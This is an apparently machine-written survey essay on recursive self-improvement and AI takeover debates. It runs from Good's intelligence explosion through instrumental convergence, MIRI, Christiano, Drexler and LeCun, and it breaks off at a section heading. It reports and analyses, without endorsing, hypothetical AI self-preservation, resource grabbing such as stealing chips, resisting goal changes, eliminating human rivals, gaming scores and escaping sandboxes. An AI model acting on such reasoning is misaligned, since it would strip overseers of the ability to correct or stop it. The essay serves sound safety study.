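# Recursive self-improvement of machine intelligence: benign and hostile scenarios for systems that redesign their own hardware

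## What it means for a machine to improve its own software and hardware

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps make better AI, which then contributes more to the next round. People may still do some or most of the work. The improved system produced in each round is called the successor, and it can be a changed copy of the old system or an entirely new one. If the process dramatically accelerates AI progress, the result is an intelligence explosion. The idea applies to hardware as much as software, because AI runs on specialised chips, and a machine that can do research could work on those chips too.

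The British statistician Irving John Good (1916–2009) coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" for a mechanism by which machines might overtake people. According to the IEEE Computer Society's 1995 biography, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he worked under Alan Turing on German ciphers at Bletchley Park and later evaluated the Perceptron, an early neural network, for IBM. The fear that machines might overtake people is much older. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of such ideas goes back to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler recommended giving up machine technology.

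### Good's argument and his condition

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which Good published in 1965, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By "ultraintelligent" Good meant that it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the passage and spells out a step that Good left to the reader, the fourth one here:

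1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than human beings can.
4. Human beings designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same goes for each machine in the series. If each one builds what it can, machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind.

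Good's argument has gaps. He compared the machine with "any man", one person at a time, but companies with thousands of specialists design modern chips and AI models. A machine could outdo each of those specialists and still fall short of the company, unless many copies of it worked together. The argument also doesn't specify how large each improvement is. If the first successor gains ten points on some scale of ability, the next gains five, and the gains keep halving, every machine is better than its maker, as the argument requires, but the total gain never reaches twenty points. Finally, a machine that can build a successor may not do so. Chalmers allows for this with "defeaters", his term for anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a disaster, a lack of inclination or active prevention.

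Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined educating a machine, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Chalmers also describes a version of the argument that depends only on processor speed, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose human-level AI needs two years of work to double the speed of processors. After the first doubling the designers themselves run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would have passed every finite level. Chalmers grants that physics rules out infinite speed. Manufacturing time would probably become an obstacle long before that limit, because the calculation counts the whole cycle as thinking time and faster thinking does not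 make a factory etch silicon faster.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation ends just before this condition. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out that most quotations do the same, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*. The omission matters because the five steps above apply to docile and defiant machines alike, and nothing in them makes docility more likely. The condition is also a strange one to rely on, because people would have to trust the machine's advice about controlling it before they had any independent means of control.

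Good (1959) had described the same two outcomes six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that the explosion would lead either to a utopia or to the "extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Barrat reports that Good ended up a pessimist. In 1998, when he received an award from the IEEE Computer Society, Good submitted a short autobiography written in the third person. In it, he said he now suspected that "survival" in the opening line of the 1965 paper should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover. Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy after Good's death.

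The story is probably true, but it depends on Barrat's account. John Gray (2023) repeats the quotation in *The human era is ending*, but this is a review of Barrat's book and adds no independent support. The IEEE Computer Society's biography is three years too early to mention it. The note's line about man constructing the "deus ex machina in his own image" also appears at the end of Good's summary of the 1965 paper, which supports the note. Gray says Good changed his mind because self-improving machines would amend their own programming and slip out of human control, but the passage Barrat prints mentions only competition between nations. The change was also less sharp than Barrat suggests, since Good had already listed extermination as a possibility in 1959.

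### The layers a system might change

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that determine how an input turns into an output. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network text, compares the network's prediction of the next word or word fragment with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times on thousands of chips. In later stages, the training program rewards good answers or completed tasks instead. Developers then usually freeze the weights and run the model inside an ordinary program, called a harness or scaffold, that passes it instructions, gives it tools and a memory, and calls it repeatedly until a task is done.

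The harness is the easiest layer to change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the model running inside a harness can edit it, which makes this the most concrete case of an AI agent rewriting itself. How far that can go is uncertain. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that frozen weights plausibly limit the model to the best performance it could reach in any harness it can write, though the paper assumes this ceiling and does not prove it. It also warns that frozen weights don't guarantee that gains will soon run out, because one rewrite can make further rewrites possible.

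Changing the weights means more training, perhaps on data or exercises that the model itself produced. A deeper change is to the training method, which includes the network's architecture, the learning algorithm, the choice of data and the rewards. A better training method can carry over to every later model, so it matters more for recursive self-improvement than a better harness does.

The remaining layers are physical. A chip begins as a specification of what it must compute, how fast and with how much power. Engineers write the design in a hardware description language, which resembles program code, and simulate it to find mistakes. Design software then translates the code into logic gates and works out where each gate and wire should go. The release of the finished design to the factory is called tape-out. The factory, or fab, makes a set of masks from the design and uses them to pattern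 the circuit onto silicon wafers layer by layer. Technicians then test, cut and package the chips. Fixing a serious mistake found at this stage usually requires new masks and another production run.

A machine could improve a chip's design, improve the manufacturing process that determines how small and reliable the transistors are, or help build more fabs. Only the design is purely information. The three resulting feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production, run at very different speeds.

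A machine that could improve only its software could act on only about half of what has been driving the growth of effective compute. Compute is the hardware used to train and run AI and the number of operations it performs, and effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on the road from human-level to superhuman AI, puts the recent growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year. Computing power per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for about 45% of that growth and hardware for the rest. The report also cites a higher estimate for algorithms, sixfold a year, which would raise software's share to about 58%.

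### One program, or people and machines together

In the strict sense, recursive self-improvement means one program rewriting itself. The classic example is computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is worth making. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, traces the term from I. J. Good through the Gödel machine to recent systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model with frozen weights improves the agent code around it and held-out tasks serve as the test.

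In 2015, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished self-modification from weak and strong recursive self-improvement, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026). Some computer viruses only self-modify, altering their code without getting better at anything. A system with weak recursive self-improvement gets better within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement requires a system to improve its own ability to improve. The paper concluded in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly met the strong standard.

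The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term far more broadly. It applies whether people do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, whether a system edits its own files or builds a new model from scratch, and whether the gains grow explosively or taper off. In this sense, the process has already begun. Ord's examples include AI that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way of multiplying matrices and helped write the code of new AI systems.

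Hardware is the main reason to adopt the broad sense. A program can edit its own source code, but it cannot edit a finished processor in the same way. A better chip has to be made in a fab, and people, design tools and quite possibly several AI systems contribute to it. The speed of progress does not depend on whether the successor counts as the same machine. However, the broad sense also includes very modest gains, so the fact that recursive self-improvement is under way is weak evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow.

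*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* distinguishes bounded self-refinement, where improvement is judged by a fixed outside test, from open-ended improvement, where the system also changes the criteria. An observer can check whether bounded refinement has made the successor better at the intended task, but after open-ended improvement the successor might be better only by a standard that its predecessor wrote.

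### Benign and hostile outcomes

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or humanity want it to pursue. Good's "aim of serving human beings" was an early statement of this idea.

An outcome is benign if the system becomes far more capable and people keep their lives, their freedom and a say in what happens. It is hostile if the system uses its growing capability to destroy or permanently disempower its rivals. A rival is any agent, human or machine, that can block the system's goals or build something that could.

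Survival alone does not make an outcome benign. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction and irreversible collapse from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it. That could happen amid material prosperity. A system could also cause a hostile outcome without hating people or even being conscious. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that it might seek resources or freedom of action simply because these help it complete a task. They also describe catastrophes that fit neither definition, such as people misusing an obedient system, or institutions gradually handing over decisions until nobody can take them back.

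In a 1962 chapter, Good proposed a single machine under the United Nations because several machines might come into conflict, but he also thought that an American and a Russian machine would presumably decide to connect themselves into one. He also noted that a machine's successor could be its rival. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so Good suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This solves the problem only if the enlarged machine still has the old one's goals.

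### Three views of where it leads

Some expect a self-improving machine to turn against its rivals. Gaining resources and avoiding being switched off make almost any goal easier to reach, so researchers call them instrumental goals. A system that humans could no longer control could therefore gain by removing anyone who might stop it.

Others think a machine could improve itself without doing harm. Its makers might give it goals that include restraint. Even a system with goals very different from ours might do better by cooperating with the people who run the chip factories than by fighting them.

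The remaining view is that improvement levels off before either possibility becomes pressing, because ideas get harder to find and experiments, chips and factories take time. Genewein and colleagues think progress may well keep accelerating, but they point out that growth in finite systems typically follows an S-shaped curve. Good also allowed for a "ceiling" on machine intelligence, though he did not expect one.

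People who expect self-improvement to plateau disagree with everyone else about whether each successor makes the next one easier or harder to build. The answer depends partly on how much of the research AI already does. In chipmaking, that share also determines how long a machine would keep needing people.

People who fear a hostile machine and people who don't disagree largely about whether a machine's goals would survive redesign. If they would not, a well-behaved system could produce a badly behaved successor, and a machine with goals of its own would have reason to be wary of building a successor. The two sides also disagree about whether a machine would gain more by eliminating its rivals than by cooperating with them, given the losses it could suffer in a fight. Experiments in which researchers threaten or obstruct current AI systems are relevant to this question, although those systems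 are much weaker than the ones in dispute.

The developers could also choose not to start the process, or they could stop it partway. If Barrat's account is accurate, Good wrote in a 1998 note that competition would prevent them from doing either.

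## The case that a self-improving machine would eliminate its rivals

The case for expecting a hostile outcome comes mostly from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. They combine the idea of instrumental goals with the claims that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal and that the first machine to improve itself quickly might be strong enough to remove anyone who stood in its way.

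When these writers say that a machine wants something, they mean only that it keeps acting to bring about a particular result. MIRI's *The Problem*, a summary of the institute's position, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but keeps playing to win.

### Intelligence does not determine goals

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and this skill serves any end equally well. A machine could use it to cure diseases, to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate digits of pi for ever.

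One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise that some goals are wrong. Bostrom replies that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine could be a superb planner without fully understanding them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

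The thesis is plausible, but it only concerns what is possible. Someone could accept it and still expect every machine people actually build to be kind, so MIRI adds a claim about likelihood. Developers can reward a neural network for good behaviour, but they have no method for giving it a particular goal or checking that it has that goal. MIRI expects training to produce proxies instead, which are goals that correlated with high scores during training but differ from what the developers intended. It compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people reproduce, and people ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until they invented junk food.

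The analogy is a good reason to expect some mismatch between intended and actual goals. It is weaker evidence about how large or dangerous the mismatch would be, because natural selection had no foresight, whereas developers can test a model, notice a bad tendency and retrain it. MIRI replies that a capable system could behave well in tests without sharing its developers' values.

### From a mathematics problem to a demand for chips

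In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that a machine with a harmless goal could still do harm. He predicted that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would try to improve themselves, preserve their goals, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom makes a similar argument, which he calls instrumental convergence, but he dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, though nobody has a drive to do so.

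Suppose engineers ask a machine to settle an unsolved mathematical conjecture, and the machine ranks its plans only by their chance of doing so. If it runs to the end on its present chips, that chance is 60%. There is also a 10% chance that its operators will shut it down early, so its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. With ten times as many chips, the 60% would become 90% and the overall chance would be 81%. If the machine could also rule out a shutdown, its overall chance would rise to 90%. More chips and continued operation are therefore both useful to the machine, even though the engineers mentioned neither when they set the task.

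The machine must still choose how to get the chips. If its operators would grant a request half the time, asking gives it an average chance of 67.5%, halfway between 54% and 81%. Stealing them would give it 81% if the theft were certain to succeed and had no other consequences, and nothing in its goal counts against stealing.

The other drives follow in the same way. If the operators gave the machine a different problem, its chance of settling the original one would fall about as far as if they had shut it down, so it has a reason to resist new goals. Better algorithms or better chips would serve the same purpose as extra chips. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro treats changes to a system's hardware and software alike because both can improve its performance for the rest of its existence. A machine short of chips could therefore have reasons to design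 new ones and eventually to control the fabs that make them.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told a similar story about a machine that uses up the Earth's resources building supercomputers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. An AI-assisted proof appeared in November 2026 without any such seizure of resources. Evidently a hard mathematical goal does not have this effect at present levels of capability, though Minsky was imagining a far more powerful machine.

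A machine might keep using resources even after reaching a goal with a clear end point, such as finding a proof. Bostrom considers a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the number repeatedly, becoming slightly more certain each time. It would stop only if extra checks carried some penalty under its goals or if it had something better to do. Building in such a penalty is one way designers could try to counteract the drive.

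Omohundro doubted that people could prevent self-improvement by forbidding it. A machine that would benefit from a change would treat any barrier as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second machine to run the improved program. This argument is weaker for hardware, because a machine cannot overcome a shortage of chip factories by writing software.

Omohundro also expected self-improving machines to remove inconsistencies from their preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to move without ever ending up better off. According to a theorem he cites from economics, an agent can avoid this kind of loss only by acting as if it gave every outcome a numerical value, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. The calculation about the conjecture assumes a machine of this sort. Bostrom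 is more cautious, because an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it never meets anyone ready to exploit them, and removing them takes effort. Real systems may therefore remain less single-minded than the theory suggests.

Both writers allow exceptions to the claim that a machine would preserve its goals, and one exception concerns how it would treat rivals. An agent that nobody trusts misses out on useful deals, so it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others inspect the change. Bostrom notes that agents able to do this could enforce agreements among themselves. The reasoning that makes a machine guard its goals could therefore sometimes make it more cooperative.

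### How people become rivals

Yudkowsky and Soares apply this reasoning to humanity in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Adler's review, they argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at almost every kind of mental work, would kill everyone because it would have both a reason to and the ability. It might do so to prevent interference, to gain resources or to avert the threat of a second superintelligence.

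People can interfere with the machine by shutting it down or changing its goals. MIRI gives the example of an AI that has to move a ball up a hill. People who get in its way are obstacles just as a wall would be, and the persistence that makes the machine useful also leads it to get past them.

People also use land, energy and materials that the machine could use for something else. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence without serious opponents could find uses for almost unlimited resources. Even if its goals concerned only a small region of space, it could use matter from elsewhere to build defences for that region or computers to plan for it. On this argument, the machine could have reason to eliminate people even if they posed no threat to it. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that very smart machines would rearrange the world for their own purposes "and we die as a side effect".

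Finally, people who have built one superintelligence can build another, and its goals might be different. The new machine could be a far more dangerous opponent than any human. Yudkowsky and Soares touch on this in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the book's website, where they warn against giving absolute power to a mind that might kill its neighbours "or prevent any neighbors from ever coming into existence".

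These reasons support different conclusions. Human interference becomes less of a concern as the machine gets stronger, because people who cannot switch it off pose little threat to it. The threat of a second superintelligence lasts longer, but the machine could deal with it by controlling the data centres and fabs, without killing anyone. That would still be a hostile outcome if people permanently lost their say in what happens. Of the three reasons, only competition for resources leads naturally to extinction, and then only if the machine gains more than it loses by taking what people need.

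In Bostrom's version, a machine that calculates pi might promote human welfare for as long as this was the best way to get more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Years of good behaviour by a weak machine would therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave once it was strong, unless people also knew why it had behaved well.

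### A lead that no one can contest

A machine with a reason to eliminate its rivals must also be able to defeat them if they fight back. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other areas large enough to let its holder completely dominate the world. He thinks the first superintelligence might gain such a lead, mainly because of recursive self-improvement.

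If two projects are six months apart and capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its competitor. If self-improvement speeds this up to one doubling a month, the same six months amount to six doublings, and the leader is 64 times as capable. Faster improvement therefore makes it less likely that anyone else will be at a similar stage when the leader pulls away.

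A lead on this scale would also change the machine's incentives. Bostrom argues that an agent with very ambitious goals would value greater intelligence especially highly if it had a chance to be the first superintelligence, because being first would give it control over the whole future. He is less sure what a superintelligence would do if it suspected that others of similar strength existed. He wrote that strategic considerations would then complicate its reasons for acquiring resources in ways nobody yet fully understood.

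A lead in software also doesn't by itself give a program power over the physical world. A program that is 64 times as capable still runs on chips that somebody else made, in buildings whose electricity somebody else can cut off. It would have to use its intelligence to gain control of weapons, factories or people before its competitors caught up or its operators intervened. In the usual story, a superintelligence does this by manipulating people and inventing new technology.

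*AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems no smarter than people might still defeat humanity if there were enough of them, because their population and resources could quickly rival those of human civilisation. The number of copies depends on the supply of chips, so in this scenario hardware growth largely determines when AI becomes dangerous.

### Selection among many machines

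Dan Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, reaches a similar conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* without assuming that any machine plans a takeover. Natural selection needs only a population whose members differ, pass on their traits and spread at different rates because of those traits. AI systems could meet all three conditions, since developers make many variants, base new models on successful old ones and drop those that do badly.

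Hendrycks argues that competition would favour systems that are good at gaining influence and resources, including at people's expense. A company that slowed its systems with safety checks could lose customers to one that did not. After many rounds of competition, the surviving systems would be those that spread best, even if nobody had intended this and most of the early systems were harmless.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) considers a long-run version of the same worry in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*. He asks whether good values have a built-in disadvantage against "locust-like" ones, roughly those that favour consuming and spreading above all else. An agent that sets aside resources for the welfare of others has less left for growth.

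At present, though, people do much of the selecting, and they have reasons to prefer safe, obedient systems. The process is closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild. It would become more dangerous if people could no longer tell safe systems from those that only looked safe, or if AI took over choosing successors.

The selection argument is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a decisive lead. Selection depends on continuing competition among many systems, and a machine that eliminated its rivals would end that competition. Competition could still produce an aggressive system that then wins outright. However, evidence that AI developers will remain close in capability supports the selection argument and weakens the case for a single dominant machine.

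### Christiano's warning

The most prominent recent warning came from Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. On 9 November 2026, he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the important decisions about what happens on Earth, and an individual who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military.

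Christiano put the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview a week later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slowed down. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

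His reason is the way AI is trained. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano and his host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, warned that training rewards AI for getting a high score, not for helping people. As systems become more capable, they learn to game the grading. Omohundro had described a simple case in his talk. A chess robot whose goal is to maximise an internal count of its wins can stop playing and just increase the count.

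A system that games a test would not necessarily try to take over the world. It could secure its score by controlling the people and computers that assign it, but it would have reason to do so only if it cared about scores beyond its current task. Christiano expects the danger soon because of recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his main short-term worry is the growing automation of AI development. Christiano thinks people could well lose control during a rapid intelligence explosion.

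Christiano's warning is also less extreme than some of the coverage. Wells's subtitle is "AI will probably kill most of us", but in the passages Wells quotes, Christiano calls it "reasonably likely" that many people would die if a takeover happened. He also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of his audience, which could be true even if the probability of such a death were below one half.

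### What the case assumes

The case depends on somebody building a superintelligence, or at least a very large number of human-level systems. Its other main assumptions are that the machine has long-range goals, is imperfectly aligned, gains a large lead, and would lose less by eliminating its rivals than by living with them.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at over 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. If all four assumptions were necessary and independent, each would need a probability of about 97% to give a total of 90%, since 0.974 to the fourth power is about 0.9. This is only a rough check, because the assumptions are related and some routes to disaster do not require all of them. Still, Sienicki and Sienicki are right that evidence for one step of such an argument does not automatically support the others.

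**Long-range goals.** Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. A system whose only goal is to produce its current answer has no reason to preserve itself afterwards. MIRI replies that solving long, difficult problems is essentially the same as pursuing a goal persistently, and that companies are trying to build systems that can do this. That is a good reason to expect persistence within a task, but it is less clear that a machine able to work on a chip design for a year must also have goals about what happens after the design is finished. Mathematicians have tried to prove how common power-seeking is among possible goals, but critics dispute how far their theorems apply to trained systems.

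**Imperfect alignment.** A machine's goals will very likely be flawed in some way, but the case depends on a flaw that leads to conflict with people. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues against Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If he is right, developers would need to make the system reliable in situations where it could seize power, rather than reproduce human values exactly. Those situations are also the hardest to test safely.

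A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem* objects that MIRI's case relies on a very fast jump to superintelligence. The critic thinks a takeover would be about three times less likely if the world had three years with AI at roughly human level, because people could study these systems and use them for safety research.

A defender compares the situation to a city raising a dragon. However slowly the dragon grows, it will one day be strong enough to burn the city down, and the lessons people learned when it was small have to hold the first time they face a large one. The critic accepts that the situations differ but not that this makes the lessons likely to fail, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. Gradual progress does not remove the danger, but it gives people more evidence and more chances to stop. It also makes one system less likely to leave all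 the others behind.

The pi-calculating machine would destroy people only if it predicted that this would let it calculate more digits than leaving them alive. A fight could damage the machine or the data centres it runs on, and killing everyone would be difficult. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in widely scattered places and that some could adapt even after a severe disaster, so anyone arguing that humanity would go extinct has to explain why those survivors would die too. As long as people run the mines, power stations and chip factories, a machine that killed them would lose its supply of new chips.

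## The case that a machine could improve itself without harm

People would not be very secure if a machine spared them only because they ran its chip factories. Many researchers and executives expect a safer outcome. Some think a machine would not want to dominate anyone. Others expect a well-designed system to keep its good goals, or think improvement doesn't require a system with goals of its own. Still others expect safety to come from the slowness of the outside world, or from customers and suppliers.

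### Intelligence without ambition

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded after serving as Meta's chief AI scientist. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, LeCun (2019) and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that people fear AI because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence and this drive went together in our primate ancestors, whose intelligence helped them rise in the group and leave more offspring. But the drive came from natural selection, which machines never went through. Intelligent animals don't always have it either. Orangutans are intelligent but mostly solitary, and the females don't seek dominance.

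In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same distinction: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He also thinks that stories about a machine wrecking the world through a badly worded goal are self-refuting. In his view, they require engineers who can build an all-powerful machine but don't test it before giving it control, and a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what people meant.

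Bostrom would accept much of this. His orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, and the machine he describes understands what people meant but has no reason to care. LeCun and Pinker therefore answer the takeover stories in films well, but they still need to answer the argument from instrumental goals.

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued this point in a 2019 Facebook exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan is to press the button, however small the risk of interference.

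LeCun replied that nobody competent would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, just as nobody would build a car without brakes. A small penalty for harming the person does fix Russell's example. Suppose the coffee is worth one point and the chance of interference is 1%. Pressing the button raises the robot's expected score from 0.99 to 1, so with a penalty of more than 0.01 points, the robot would score higher by not pressing it.

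However, that penalty covers only the harm the designers thought of. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that people want to prevent this too, and a penalty for injuring them would not stop the robot from building the force field. LeCun responded that designers can update an objective when problems appear, as Facebook did when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell took the same episode as evidence for his own side, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people.

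LeCun's answer also applies better to the machines he hopes to build than to existing ones. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects future systems to pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for AI that is "safe by design not by fine-tuning" and said that current language models rely on fine-tuning. These models now help with AI research, so self-improvement could begin without the built-in guardrails he favors.

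LeCun was still confident when Forlini (2026) interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Forlini asked about recent incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said the agents were doing what people had asked of them, and he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He may be right, but this is hardly reassuring, because Omohundro predicted that machines would get past barriers in just this way, without any wish for power.

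### Good goals that protect themselves

If a system judges every plan by its present goals, it will judge plans for its successor the same way. This makes a badly aligned machine dangerous, but it also means that a system that cares about people would give a low score to a successor that did not. It would have reason to test each new version, reject any whose goals had shifted, and wait if it couldn't tell. Its ability to check might also improve with each round. People would then have to get the goals right only once, while the system was still weak enough to correct.

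In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic post, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that future models might be aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find alignment methods that people have missed. If the models failed to find any, they might be wise enough to stop. But Favaro and Clark also describe a scenario in which the occasional misalignment of today's models compounds as they build successors, until people lose control.

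A system that tries to preserve its goals may still fail. If each redesign had an independent 99% chance of keeping the goals intact, they would have only about a 60% chance of surviving fifty redesigns. A careful system could improve these odds by reversing errors, but only if it could recognise them.

A system that holds firmly to its goals would also guard a slightly wrong goal, even against the people trying to fix it. Developers therefore have to choose between such a system and one that lets people change its goals, and the first is attractive only if they are already confident the goals are right.

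In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) doubts that people can leave alignment to AI. He welcomes help from AI agents, which already do some alignment research under human direction. But if people hand over all of it, building the AI that takes over is the last alignment work they do. If they get that wrong, later rounds start from the mistake. He calls relying on this handover a "Hail Mary", though better than nothing.

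A defender could answer that the first system needs only to seek correction of its mistakes and to stop when it is unsure, which is less demanding than having perfect values. Experiments can test whether training can produce even these traits and whether they would persist through redesign.

### Improvement as a set of services

Both sides of that dispute imagine a single system with goals that builds its own replacement. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) argues that AI research can be automated without such a system. The research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips. None of them requires a system that can do everything, so developers can automate them one at a time. Progress could then accelerate without any program rewriting itself.

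In Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems performs tasks for clients, and one of those tasks is developing new services. General intelligence would belong to the collection as a whole. The collection could produce an agent that transforms itself, and that agent might be dangerous, but the collection would not need one to improve.

In chip design, for example, one AI service might propose a layout, a second simulate it and a third search for faults. Engineers would choose among the results and decide whether to manufacture a design. The layout service would have to deliver its layout within a fixed time and budget. Drexler argues that seeking extra resources or resisting shutdown would make it worse at this job, so pressure to perform well would work against the instrumental goals that Bostrom and Omohundro describe.

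He also separates learning from competence. A machine can be very capable without continuing to learn as people do when they work. A model with frozen weights stays the same, so inspectors could study the version that customers use, although it can still surprise them in situations they never tested.

Drexler considers automated research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and he thinks people could keep control of it. He also sees little pressure to hand strategic decisions over to machines. A government choosing a strategy usually has time to weigh advice, whereas a battlefield system may have to react faster than a person can.

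The main objection is that people want agents, as Drexler concedes, and developers have since built them. Favaro and Clark describe agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. At Anthropic, versions of a single general-purpose model, Claude, write and review code and run experiments. This is quite different from Drexler's specialised tools, although people still choose most of the problems. Drexler replies that a world that already has superintelligent security services need not be vulnerable to agents that arrive later. His reply depends on the security services arriving before the agents, which already exist.

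Drexler expects that organisations using AI services might still eagerly pursue the instrumental goals that the services themselves lack. Obedient services could help one company or government dominate everyone else.

LeCun also thinks people would direct the work. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares future AI to a staff of research assistants. Even if they are better at research than people, he says, "we will still be their boss". He likens the relationship to that of a PhD adviser and student, except that the student is supposed to become independent eventually.

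Conitzer questions how much such authority would mean. His example is a judge deciding on bail after a program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar question, people will find it very hard to overrule a superhuman AI that recommends an even more capable successor. LeCun answers that an adviser doesn't limit what a student can achieve, and that people will keep choosing what AI works on because the tools exist to serve them. He is probably right that people can set a direction without following every step. But approving a successor means checking the AI's work, which can take far more understanding than setting its direction.

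### Slow processes outside the laboratory

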